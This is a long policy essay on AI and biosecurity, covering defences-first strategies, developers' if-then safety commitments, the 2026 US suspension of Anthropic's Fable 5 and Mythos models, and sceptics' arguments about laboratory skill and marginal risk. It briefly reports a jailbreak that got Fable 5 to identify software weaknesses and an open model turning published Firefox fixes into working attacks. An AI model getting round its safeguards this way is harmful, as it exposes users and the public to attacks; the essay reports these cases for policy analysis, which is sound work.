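A defence will be ready in time if its lead time is no longer than the buffer plus any warning before the capability first appeared. The next table shows how much of that warning a defence would need. The lead times are invented, but the lags are in the range of Epoch's estimates.

| Lead time of the defence | Earlier warning needed with a 4-month lag | Earlier warning needed with a 7-month lag |
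|---|---|---|
| 3 months | None | None |
| 1 year | 8 months | 5 months |
| 4 years | 3 years 8 months | 3 years 5 months |

The buffer may be long enough for a quick defence, such as an update to screening software. Work on slow defences has to start years before any model has the capability, so it makes little difference whether the lag is four months or seven. On slow defences, supporters of the buffer should therefore agree with people who want to build countermeasures in advance, though the two groups still disagree about whether to hold AI back as well.

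Toner accepts that the buffer may be too short or the defences too hard to build, in which case attacks could do enormous damage. She still prefers her strategy because permanent restrictions would be invasive and ineffective. She also favours delaying open releases. A delay of a year or two would be much longer than the present lag, but it would need Chinese developers to cooperate, since they make many of the best open-weight models.

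Others hope that AI will shorten the lead times. How much time it saves depends on which part of the work it speeds up. A vaccine might take four years, one for design and analysis and three for trials, manufacture and distribution. If AI made design and analysis ten times faster, the vaccine would still take 3.1 years. If it also cut the other three years by a third, the total would fall to 2.1 years. The COVID-19 vaccines showed that design and analysis, the part AI can most easily speed up, can already be fast.

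Another reply is that defenders will always have better models than attackers who rely on open ones, and could, for example, use next year's model to develop vaccines against viruses designed with this year's. Toner thinks this can partly work in some cases, but a better model does not help much if the vaccine factory takes years to build.

### Giving defenders the tools first

OpenAI is trying to put this view into practice. In April 2026 it introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-science research, and in May it announced a programme to help defenders use it. As described in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, OpenAI sponsors access for vetted developers of biodefence tools, who can apply from anywhere in the world. It also gives access to selected US government and allied teams with approved public health or biodefence missions.

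The first users are working on different kinds of defence. Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which builds screening systems for DNA orders, plans to test whether the model can help recognise dangerous sequences, including new designs, by what they do. The US government's Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is examining whether AI can help it choose better candidates for medical countermeasures (vaccines, drugs, antidotes and diagnostics). The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory intends to use the model in protein engineering. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which aims to have vaccines ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat, also gets access. Most of this work was planned or exploratory when OpenAI announced it, so it is not yet evidence that any defence will arrive sooner.

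In June the company followed with an action plan, OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026). The plan aims to build strong defences with trusted partners "before less responsible actors can use similar capabilities for harm", which is the logic of the adaptation buffer. Its five parts are access for defenders, faster medical countermeasures, early warning, better diagnosis and response, and measurement of the results. OpenAI concedes that "Biology is physical" and that progress depends on laboratories, factories and health services. It asks governments to fund testing and support manufacturing capacity, which would leave them with much of the slow work.

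OpenAI describes the programme as "defensive acceleration", but the programme leaves out the decentralised part of Buterin's idea. Buterin wants defences that work without assuming that the right people are in charge. OpenAI decides who counts as a trusted defender and can withdraw access. It has a good reason to restrict access, since a model that anyone could use to develop countermeasures might also help an attacker.

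*Deterrence by Resilience*, which Harvard's Belfer Center published in August 2026, proposes a much larger programme for the US government. It aims to make adversaries less confident that a biological attack would succeed, spread or bring them any strategic advantage. The programme would include nationwide wastewater monitoring, better methods of tracing an attack to its source, and a reserve of private laboratories and factories that the government could call on in an emergency. A dedicated fund would pay for early warning, with extra money released automatically in a crisis.

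This kind of deterrence should work best on states, which have strategic aims and much to lose if investigators identify them. It would do less to deter someone who wants to kill as many people as possible and does not expect to survive, although the same defences would still limit the harm. It cannot deter anyone until the defences are credible, and some of them will take years to build.

The Belfer Center wants binding regulation as well as resilience. The rules would cover advanced AI models above set thresholds of computing power and biological capability, and would include safety tests before release and monitoring afterwards. Governments can therefore support building defences quickly without leaving developers to regulate themselves.

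### Why biology is harder to repair than software

The best precedent for giving defenders a head start comes from cybersecurity, where Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview. But even in software, a head start has limits. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned published security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release. Publishing the fixes revealed the weaknesses while users were still exposed to them.

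Vaccines take much longer to deploy than software patches, and even after a vaccine reaches people, they have to agree to take it. A patch usually removes the weakness in the software, while a vaccine against one virus may do nothing against the next.

Searching for weaknesses is also more dangerous in biology than in software. A company can safely attack a copy of its own network, but a scientist who looks for new ways to make a virus more harmful may create the knowledge or organism that an attacker needs. OpenAI excludes dangerous gain-of-function research, which includes experiments that make pathogens more harmful, from the approved uses for its biodefence work. The exclusion is sensible, but it means biological defenders cannot use the model as freely as software defenders can.

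DNA screening is the closest biological equivalent to patching software, because companies can test their screening against difficult cases and update it quickly, without waiting for clinical trials. Early access to new AI models could also help teams that analyse outbreak data, but it would do much less for defences that depend on factories and buildings.

### Whether AI favours defence or attack

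The argument for using AI to speed up defence assumes that AI will help defenders at least as much as attackers. In *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026), Edward You, who represented the FBI when the US government wrote its 2010 guidance on DNA screening, calls for at least as much attention to AI's solutions as to its threats. But AI could produce useful solutions and still help attackers more than defenders.

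Attackers start with several advantages over defenders in biology. According to *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, synthesising a pathogen might cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, while vaccines, stockpiles and response staff cost billions and need funding indefinitely. An attacker can choose from more than 1,500 known human pathogens, and defenders have to prepare for all of them. Attackers can also keep trying after repeated failures.

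AI could reduce some of these disadvantages by making it cheaper to design a vaccine for each pathogen. However, it would not remove the physical work of testing a vaccine for safety and making billions of doses. Someone who releases a contagious virus needs no clinical trial and much less production, because the virus copies itself. If AI saved attackers and defenders the same number of months of research, it could therefore help attackers more.

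Defenders have better access to money and equipment than attackers, and they can use the best models without safeguards that get in their way. Attackers have to hide, their models may be months behind, and they still need materials and laboratory skill.

AI seems most likely to favour defenders in screening and outbreak detection, where much of the work is analysing data. It will probably do less for clean air and masks, which protect against the widest range of pathogens but depend mostly on making and installing equipment. Nobody has measured the overall balance between attackers and defenders. OpenAI promises to study both the risks and the defensive benefits, but its action plan gives no figures for how much time AI has saved on any defence.

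Toner's argument would hold even if AI favoured attackers, because many of the defences she proposes do not use AI. It depends mainly on her claim that restrictions on access cannot last. An attacker advantage would do more to weaken the argument that developers should keep advancing AI because defenders need it. If attackers gain more than defenders from each new model, faster progress increases the risk unless defenders get a long enough head start.

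AI developers also have a commercial interest in that argument, because it lets them present more capable models as part of the solution without having to delay a product. In its action plan, OpenAI asks governments to modernise procurement, which could make it easier for them to buy AI services, and proposes no binding limits on developers. The company may still be right about the benefits, but before relying on them, governments should ask for independent evidence that a particular defence will be ready sooner and that attackers will not gain more than defenders from the same model.

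## The case for acting when a model crosses a set threshold

Building a vaccine factory or slowing AI now means acting on a forecast of when AI will become dangerous. Supporters of threshold rules would instead agree now on what to do, and do it when a test shows that a model has crossed the threshold. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) explains how such a rule would work. Karnofsky had helped develop the idea the year before with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. He is married to the president of Anthropic, one of three leading developers that had published such rules when the paper appeared, and he discloses a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through his spouse.

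### How an if-then commitment works

An if-then commitment starts with a capability that triggers action, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire. In his main example, a model reaches the tripwire if its advice would give an attacker a substantial chance, say more than 10 per cent, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. He assumes the attacker has a college education but no deep expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend.

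The developer of such a model may then release it only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting this advice, and must store it so securely that terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain it. Secure storage matters because anyone who has a model's parameters can undo the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests.

A test has to show when a model has the capability that triggers the safeguards. Since evaluators cannot let novices make a real weapon, Karnofsky describes substitutes. These include laboratory work with harmless agents and having a human expert play a future AI model, to see where advice helps most. The most common tests in 2024 were simpler, such as questions about biology and chemistry. A model that does badly on easy questions is probably far from the tripwire, but a good score doesn't establish how close a model is. Karnofsky therefore suggests a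 buffer, with safeguards required once tests suggest the capability is close.

The developer must not release the model, or even store it, until the safeguards are ready. Karnofsky expects this would usually mean pausing development at the first warning signs. In principle, the developer's own model is then never left unprotected, however long the safeguards take.

### Why people who disagree might accept the same rule

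People can support the same if-then commitment without agreeing on when, or whether, the capability will arrive. Someone who thinks it is a year away can support the commitment because it should soon produce strong safeguards, while someone who thinks it is decades away or will never arrive can do so because the commitment should require little more than regular testing.

The claim that developers bear costs only when the danger appears is roughly right, but they have to start spending earlier. Karnofsky quotes Anthropic as saying that several of its teams had greatly increased hiring to have a reasonable chance of finishing the next level of safeguards in time. He counts this as a benefit, since a commitment with a deadline gives a company a reason to plan. If powerful models cannot be sold without strong safeguards, developers may also compete to build those safeguards.

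Two people who expect different test results can agree to the same rule, but their agreement is incomplete unless it also covers what to do when the results are unclear. Anthropic and OpenAI both had to decide how to handle unclear results in 2025.

### Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company came to apply ASL-3, one of the graded standards of protection in its policy at the time. Until then, all its models had operated under ASL-2, the baseline. ASL-3 required stronger protection against misuse and theft, and its threshold was close to today's CB-1 category.

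The process began with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an earlier model that Anthropic judged far enough below the threshold to release under ASL-2. Anthropic did see some improvement on stand-in tasks for biological weapons work, and it expected later models to approach or cross the threshold. It decided to put the stronger protections on its next most advanced model whether or not they proved necessary, because it wanted them ready before any model required them and expected the first version to need correcting.

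That next model, Claude Opus 4, scored clearly higher in Anthropic's tests. It did better on tasks related to acquiring viruses, and its behaviour in sessions with experts was more concerning. Some outside testers reported that its performance was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tested. Claude Sonnet 4, released at the same time, improved more modestly, and Anthropic kept it under ASL-2.

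In May 2025, Anthropic released Opus 4 under ASL-3 without having established that the model had crossed the threshold. It wrote that it "could not rule out the need" for ASL-3, and that determining whether a model has crossed a threshold takes longer the closer the model is to it. The new protections included more than 100 security controls against theft and filters that at first targeted only biological weapons. Anthropic ruled out the need for the next level, ASL-4, and said it might return to ASL-2 if further tests showed that the model had not crossed the threshold.

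As Anthropic summarised its policy, a model needed the higher standard if it had reached the threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that it was sufficiently far below. On that wording, the safeguards were compulsory even if Anthropic was unsure whether the model had reached the threshold, although calling them a precaution suggests that they went beyond what the policy demanded.

### OpenAI's decision on ChatGPT agent

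OpenAI made a similar choice two months later with ChatGPT agent, which could research a subject in many steps and operate websites for its user. The company treated the model as having High capability in biology, so it needed to have sufficient safeguards in place at launch.

In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, written for NTI, the biosecurity specialist Teran praised OpenAI for doing this without definitive evidence of risk. She explained that OpenAI had concluded that someone making a biological weapon would need the model's help for weeks or months, so it looked for patterns of prolonged misuse as well as blocking individual requests. It could also suspend accounts or, in extreme cases, contact the police. Teran left open whether this would work, asking how well the system would resist attempts to get round it and how quickly OpenAI would notice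 a malicious user.

### How the burden of proof moved

In both of these decisions, the developer applied safeguards because it could not show that its model was safe enough without them. A strict reading of an if-then commitment would have required no action until a test showed that the model was dangerous.

Suppose a developer releases a new model every four months, and its evaluators put the chance that each of five successive models has crossed the threshold at 2, 10, 40, 80 and 97 per cent. If the rule requires safeguards only when evaluators are 95 per cent confident that a model has crossed, safeguards begin with the fifth model. If the rule requires safeguards unless evaluators are 95 per cent confident that a model has not crossed, safeguards begin with the second, a year earlier. If the fourth model is in fact the first dangerous one, the developer would release it without safeguards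 under the first rule, and would restrict two harmless models unnecessarily under the second.

A threshold rule that requires safeguards whenever a dangerous capability can't be ruled out is therefore a form of early action, at least for safeguards on models. This weakens the original compromise, because sceptics who expected to accept only testing now find filters on models that nobody has shown to be dangerous. The problem may also be permanent, since Karnofsky thinks developers will probably never be able to rule out a tripwire capability completely. If they demanded complete certainty, every advanced model would need the safeguards, and the threshold would no longer distinguish between them.

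The cautious rule is still reasonable for filters, because a developer can adjust or remove them. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how the company rewrote the rules for one model's biology filter to allow a wider range of harmless work. Researchers had lost some useful help in the meantime, but the company could correct the mistake. The same level of doubt would be a much weaker reason to stop developing a model altogether. A response should require more proof if it sacrifices more or is harder to reverse.

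### Society's defences are outside the rule

ASL-3 and OpenAI's High category both commit a developer to protecting its own models. Anthropic's and OpenAI's decisions in 2025 did not oblige any government to stockpile masks or reserve vaccine capacity. Karnofsky acknowledges that the danger depends on such measures as well as on AI. For example, strict enough limits on DNA synthesis might make some weapons impossible to produce even with expert advice.

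A commitment also covers only the company that makes it, so it cannot stop a rival from releasing a comparable model without safeguards. Karnofsky sees a case for a rule against releasing the weights of any model that has reached the tripwire. He leaves open whether the rule would be worthwhile, because open-weight models also have large benefits.

Governments could make if-then commitments of their own, but they would need different thresholds for different defences. A sign that a model may soon help novices could trigger an update to DNA screening. A defence that takes longer to develop, such as a new vaccine, would need a much lower threshold, which models may already have passed. If they have, an if-then commitment would require governments to start now.

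### Developers can rewrite the rule

The developers who make these commitments also choose the thresholds, run most of the tests and judge whether their safeguards are good enough. Some left themselves a lot of discretion from the start. According to Karnofsky, Google DeepMind's 2024 framework listed dangerous capabilities and possible safeguards but let the company decide case by case which safeguards a capability required.

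Anthropic has revised its thresholds several times, but its most important change was to what it does when safeguards are not ready. In 2025 it described its Responsible Scaling Policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause development when adequate safeguards were missing. That month, Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

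In 2024 Karnofsky suggested that early commitments could include a similar escape clause, under which a developer might stop complying if a rival that followed no such rule was close to building more capable models. But the condition that Semafor reported could apply much of the time, since leading developers are often closely matched. The original design also relied on the pledge to wait to prevent an unprotected period. Without that pledge, a company making an if-then commitment states which safeguards it intends to have but gives much less assurance that it will have them in time.

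Critics had complained before the change. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in May 2025 just before Opus 4's release, pointed out that such plans were voluntary and that the United States had no binding rules for the most advanced models.

The developers' best reply is that nobody knew how to write these rules well at first. Anthropic said its first version of ASL-3 would almost certainly be imperfect, and Karnofsky compared the field to prototyping, in which many tests and safeguards could look ill-conceived within a year or two. That is a good reason to revise a test or a definition, but a weaker reason to let a company relax the consequences of failing a test, especially when the company stands to gain. Karnofsky did not expect voluntary commitments to hold back companies racing for large commercial opportunities, and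 he wanted governments eventually to regulate developers more strictly than they would regulate themselves.

### Who decides that a model is too dangerous

In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to suspend two models without waiting for such regulation. They were Claude Fable 5, its newest public model, and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected partners. The government was concerned about hacking, but officials might respond similarly to concerns about biology.

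Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos on Tuesday 9 June. Amazon researchers then found a jailbreak, a way round a model's safeguards, that got Fable 5 to identify software weaknesses. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that by Friday evening the Commerce Department had used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

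SecureBio's summary, that the department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals, omits much of what happened that day. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), officials spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that a call at 1 p.m. then gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of an unspecified national security threat. Fortune (2026) also attributed the 90 minutes to a source familiar with Anthropic. The formal order did not arrive until 5:21 p.m. The evidence for the 90-minute deadline therefore comes from the company's side, and these accounts differ from SecureBio's on what Anthropic had to do.

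The two sides also disagree about whether a ban was avoidable. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official says Anthropic did not take seriously enough the government's request to fix the problem. A source close to the company says its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

Officials gave several reasons for the order. One applied the defences-first argument to a single model, telling Axios that the jailbreak had alarmed the administration and that the model had to stay locked down until the government strengthened its own security systems, perhaps within weeks. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that, in the order itself, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited possible use by military intelligence in China, Russia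 and other countries.

Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and exposed no special capability. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several less capable models found the same weaknesses, and that every model the company tested could reproduce the Amazon report's one demonstration of how to exploit a weakness. Its earlier *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) warned that applying the same standard to every developer would halt essentially all new releases. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

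The company then trained a new filter that it says stops the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, although the filter also blocks more harmless programming requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

The dispute was mostly about whether the safeguards were good enough, which a capability threshold does not settle. Everyone agreed that the underlying model was very good at hacking. Anthropic acknowledged that governments had no agreed standard for when a jailbreak should make them act, and it began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. They would score a jailbreak by how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how much effort an attack still requires, and how easily others could find the technique. If Anthropic's comparison with other models is right, the Amazon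 finding would have scored low on the first criterion.

There was no public process for that argument. Commerce had used a confidential "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted soon afterwards that the government had published neither the order nor its reasons. The letter became public when Bloomberg printed it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the basis for the order "novel and uncertain", partly because someone who sends questions to a model never receives the technology itself.

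In July, Commerce Undersecretary Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). He said it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He also pointed to a June executive order that asks agencies to set up a voluntary scheme for developers to share models up to 30 days before release. When a congressman asked how to make the next company cooperate, Kessler replied that companies now knew the government had tools to limit the spread of their models.

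In late June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. The company called this a short-term step, said such a process should not become the long-term default, and wanted a repeatable procedure for later releases.

Without a clear procedure, developers may also become less willing to report dangerous capabilities. Kahn quotes the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus, who argued that Anthropic had invited the order by describing its product as a munition. If announcing that a model may have crossed a threshold can lead to a ban within hours, a company has a reason to delay the announcement or set the threshold higher. Threshold rules depend heavily on companies' own reports, so governments that want honest reports need to say in advance who will judge them, by what standard, and what will happen afterward.

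## The case for waiting until the danger is demonstrated

Threshold rules depend on tests of AI models, and sceptics doubt that anyone can learn much about real attacks from such tests. A model may answer hard questions about viruses while the person asking is still unable to grow one.

Some sceptics believe the risk is small. Claus Wilke, a biologist who has designed viruses on a computer and works on AI systems for designing proteins, accepts that somebody may one day cause some harm with an AI-designed agent. But he is "quite confident" that nobody needs to worry about one that kills millions, "at least not for another few decades" (quoted in Belshaw, *AI-engineered superviruses probably aren't going to kill us all any time soon*).

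Other sceptics say only that nobody has shown the risk to be large. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance that an engineered pandemic causes an irreversible existential catastrophe by 2100 at 1 in 30, compared with 1 in 10,000 for natural pandemics. *Exaggerating the risks part 13 Ord on biorisk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that he gives too little support for either number. Even if the post is right, the risk from engineered pandemics could still be high.

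People who think the risk is small have a reason to spend the money on something else, while those who think it is unproven can't be confident that waiting is safe and have a reason to pay for better evidence.

### Laboratory skill as a barrier

Instructions for most of the relevant techniques have been published for decades, so access to instructions, which AI may improve, may never have been the main obstacle. Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge*, an essay for the Golden Gate Institute for AI, makes this case from conversations with biosecurity professionals who have spent decades in laboratories. Even pipetting (moving small measured amounts of liquid) can take a student more than 50 attempts to get right. A stray bacterium can overwhelm a culture within hours, and a beginner in an improvised laboratory might take weeks to understand why the cultures kept failing. Biologists learn to avoid such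 mistakes by working beside someone experienced, as plumbers and surgeons do.

A weapons programme also needs an organisation that can hold together and connect one stage to the next. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, an article published by Georgetown University, argues that assessments of AI neglect both these organisational demands and tacit knowledge. Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons* features one of the main scholars behind this argument, who has studied how such problems held back both states and terrorists.

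In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, written for SecureBio in October 2026, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak replied that the simplest way to misuse biology requires only basic laboratory skills. They think people use the term "tacit knowledge" for several abilities that take very different amounts of time to learn.

| Ability | SecureBio's estimate of the time needed |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
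| Carrying out a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

On this view, Olvera is right about the last rows of the table, but an attacker might never need what those rows describe. SecureBio points out that US universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science in 2022, and about 7,500 students enter an international competition in engineering biology each year. Jason Kaelber, the Rutgers virologist who wrote the War on the Rocks article on AI-designed viruses, recalls producing live poliovirus within weeks as a 19-year-old laboratory intern. He says tens of thousands of workers have the necessary skills, although some viruses are far harder to produce than others.

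These examples show that many people can learn the skills, but most of them probably learned with teachers and proper equipment, as Olvera would expect. SecureBio's times are also estimates based on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, not trial results.

SecureBio's argument also complicates the case for worrying about AI. If basic skills are enough and so many people already have them, lack of skill can't be the main reason attacks are rare. People with the skills may instead lack the motive, and it is less obvious that AI would change that. SecureBio left how AI alters the barriers for a later essay.

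Others think AI can supply some of the missing knowledge directly. The Belfer Center says language models can substitute for knowledge that people used to acquire over decades. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) warns that safety assessments may create a false sense of security if they rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier. Its evidence includes a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. Chemistry is an imperfect comparison for biology, because a trace of contamination usually matters little in chemistry, but a living contaminant multiplies.

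A former official says in Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* (2026) that AI makes people with limited experience more likely to succeed in experiments. Axios adds that the work still takes a huge amount of manual labour.

### What AI adds to the existing risk

Marginal risk is the risk an AI system adds to what was already possible without it. To measure it, researchers have to estimate how likely the same kind of attack is to succeed with and without AI, and how much harm it would do in each case, but many warnings cover only one of the two cases.

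According to *How to solve AI biosecurity*, the biochemist and former UN weapons inspector Rocco Casagrande brought a dozen test tubes to the White House for a demonstration in 2023. They held ingredients that could start a pandemic if someone assembled them correctly, and a chatbot had supplied the recipe. A sceptic would ask whether Casagrande could have found the same recipe with a search engine, and whether anyone without his training could have assembled the ingredients.

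Sceptics can say much the same about the five cases Anthropic disclosed in September 2026. One concerned bird flu research, and Wain-Hobson's *Anthropic Park* quotes Anthropic's own estimate that Claude gave "primarily clerical assistance in data analysis, study ideation and design". Marc Eloit, a virologist retired from the Institut Pasteur, said that every case he had seen could have been carried out without AI. But Wain-Hobson's *Anthropic Park 2* reports that Eloit also said AI puts the protocols within reach of more people, and that the risk of AI discovering new ways to make viruses more harmful is "very real".

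Invented numbers can illustrate Eloit's point about more people attempting attacks. Suppose that ten groups would attempt an attack over a decade without AI, each with a 1 per cent chance of success, so the expected number of successful attacks is 0.1. If AI raises each group's chance to 2 per cent, the expected number rises to 0.2. If AI also persuades ten more groups that an attack is worth trying, it rises to 0.4. A study that compared only how well users performed would detect the first increase but miss the second.

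Sceptics can still reasonably ask for a comparison, and the first results give them some support. In a trial with more than a hundred participants, mostly students, access to language models from 2025 didn't help enough to change overall success in the laboratory, according to Kaelber. But the claim that the marginal risk is small also needs numbers, and few of the people who make it have offered any.

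### Aum Shinrikyo and the rarity of attacks

In *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Olvera counts only one fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s, the anthrax letters of 2001. She thinks biological weapons are rare partly because they are bad weapons. An attacker can't aim a contagious virus or control when it spreads, and vaccinating one's own side beforehand would give the plan away. Bombs, guns and chemical weapons serve most purposes better. AI also makes some of those easier to use, so it may not make attackers more likely to choose biological weapons.

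The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, best known for the sarin attack on the Tokyo subway, also tried to use a biological weapon and failed. Olvera reports that it had an estimated $1 billion and a team that included doctors, engineers and microbiologists. Members sprayed what they believed was anthrax from a rooftop in Tokyo's Kameido district and harmed nobody. Their strain was not virulent enough, the concentration was too low, and the thick liquid clogged the equipment. The attack would still have failed if they had corrected any one of these faults. The team had scientific training but no experience with the particular steps involved.

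Aum's failure is good evidence that money and general scientific training aren't enough. It is weaker evidence about a similar group with a capable AI adviser, because much of what Aum lacked was judgement that an experienced person could have put into words. SecureBio distinguishes this kind of knowledge from muscle memory, and an AI model is more likely to supply the former. The adviser would have to be reliable, though, and users without relevant expertise tended to miss Mythos 5.1's errors.

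Olvera reports two very different estimates of how many people in the United States could misuse viral genomes today. Matt Sharkey of RAND started with about 100,000 academic biologists and arrived at 6,000 to 10,000. Including the private sector, he thought the number might be one and a half to three times as high. Michael Montague started with 400,000 to 700,000 people, including technicians and industry scientists. He estimated that one in ten knows how to turn an assembled genome into a live virus, one laboratory in ten has the right equipment, and one person in a hundred could work there undetected for hundreds of days. Multiplying these fractions leaves 40 to 70 people.

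If AI taught the missing technique to everyone in Montague's group, his total would rise tenfold, to between 400 and 700, but the limits on equipment and unsupervised access would remain. The added risk from AI therefore depends largely on whether knowledge is harder to get than equipment or access. The two experts disagreed most about how hard the technique is and whether anyone would notice a person using a laboratory at night.

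Few of the people who could carry out a biological attack would want to. David Manheim, who founded a research organisation concerned with long-term risks, says in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that motivated people rarely have the expertise and resources. Transformer replies that widespread access to AI could narrow this gap. Giving the skill to many more people could raise the risk a lot even if no more people had the motive.

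The historical record is also too short to rule out a serious danger. If the chance of a mass-casualty attack by bioterrorists had been 2 per cent every year, there would still have been about a 45 per cent chance of forty years without one. At the same rate, the chance of at least one attack over the next twenty years would be about one in three. The record is strong evidence against a very high annual risk before AI, but it is much weaker evidence about a low one, or about how AI will change the risk.

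### Designing something worse than nature

The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine published a report for the Department of Defense in March 2025. According to the University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI enabled biological threats*, the report considered designing molecules such as toxins, modifying known pathogens to make them more harmful, and designing viruses from scratch. The report judged that existing or near-term AI tools could help design such molecules. The Connected Ideas Project, a newsletter, gave the sceptical view that AI was still far from being able to design a working new virus, and that it helped mainly with design and did little to remove the bottlenecks in building and testing.

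By the end of 2025, Stanford researchers had used AI to design new viruses that infect bacteria. The virologist Wain-Hobson, in *Academics, it's so simple. Do no harm*, points out that only 16 of the 285 genomes they built were viable, although the model had learned from 14,266 genomes of similar viruses. He says the data available for questions about human disease would be minute. Kaelber adds that every viable design was at least 92 per cent identical to a known virus. The experiment suggests the newsletter's "far beyond" is too strong, but it doesn't show that AI can invent a human pathogen.

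Wilke argues that biology limits what a designer could achieve, because more lethal viruses generally spread less easily. Seasonal flu spreads easily, while H5N1 bird flu causes more severe disease but has not spread well between people. Nobody has done the basic research needed to combine these traits, and Wilke sees no reason to think AI could work it out without long and expensive experiments. He considers COVID-19 close to the worst case, because many infections were mild enough that people ignored them and spread the virus. He doubts that an AI-designed virus could do more damage.

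Even if Wilke is right about that limit, an attack on the scale of COVID-19 would still be a catastrophe. The 1918 influenza also suggests that the limit may be higher than he thinks. His more important claim, that designing such a virus is virtually impossible, rests on his judgement of how slowly the basic science will advance.

Kaelber takes a position between Wilke and the people who fear the end of civilisation. He says dismissive biologists encourage complacency, and he includes Wilke and David Bellamy, both AI experts with experience designing viruses, among them. He thinks AI tools already beat experts at some design tasks and let moderately skilled people change the properties of existing viruses, but don't remove the need for materials and a trained technician.

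He expects the work to need smaller teams over time. In 2022, about one in a thousand proteins that researchers designed to bind to a target worked. By 2025 about half did, so a team may now need to test far fewer designs to find one that works. Success with proteins doesn't guarantee success with whole viruses, but the change shows how quickly a reassuring failure rate can become outdated.

### Rules that aim at the wrong thing

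If experts disagree about which obstacle matters most, lawmakers may regulate the wrong one. Kaelber says the most important AI tools for designing biological agents are specialised models that cost far less to develop than the leading chatbots. Slowing the chatbots or strengthening their safeguards would therefore probably do less against biological threats than against hacking. He thinks much of the safety debate has focused on the wrong targets, for reasons discussed in *The Real Risk of AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber and Wiley, 2026). The Stanford biologist Drew Endy also thinks current chatbots have a relatively limited effect on biological risk and expects models built for biology to matter more, according to the Greek news site enikos.gr's summary of a New York Times article.

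The Georgetown article recommends focusing policy on how people acquire expertise and connect the stages of a weapons programme, instead of regulating each new technology by default. A law based on this approach would be very different from one that required filters on chatbots.

A mistaken law may also last a long time, since Congress could take as long to correct it as to pass it. Meanwhile, it could cost money and slow useful research. The Hoover Institution's *Biosecurity Really* argues that losing American leadership in biotechnology would add to biosecurity risks, so a rule that drove research abroad could make the country less safe.

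These are good reasons for lawmakers to write narrow rules with expiry dates, but not to delay every rule. Wain-Hobson describes a 2026 US policy that prohibits researchers from turning AI-assisted designs into real pathogens. Officials can apply that policy without first establishing how much a chatbot helps a novice, though other countries may not follow it.

The two sides disagree much less about physical defences. Even Wilke wants surveillance for new pathogens, routine vaccination, research on rapid vaccines and antivirals, and cleaner indoor air.

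### What would change sceptics' minds

Olvera says several developments could worry her more. Robots and automated laboratories could reduce the skill an attacker needs. Existing systems need experts to calibrate them for each new task, but they will take over more of the skilled work as they become more common and varied, which Kaelber expects to happen in the 2030s. If weapons that target people by ancestry or sex ever became feasible, they would remove one reason attackers avoid biology. Large economic shifts could also leave more people angry enough to want such weapons.

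For people who call the risk unproven, the most useful evidence would come from trials in which novices with AI complete laboratory work that similar novices with only the internet cannot. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) also gives more weight to what a person can do in the laboratory than to a model's test scores. Eloit's comment suggests that a real case that nobody could have carried out without AI would also be evidence.

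Wilke wants evidence, or at least a plausible chain of causes, before he believes that AI could design a virus that avoids the trade-off between lethality and spread. His objection would be harder to answer safely because, as with mirror bacteria, the most direct test would be to make such a virus.

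## How close the capability is, and whether tests would show it in time

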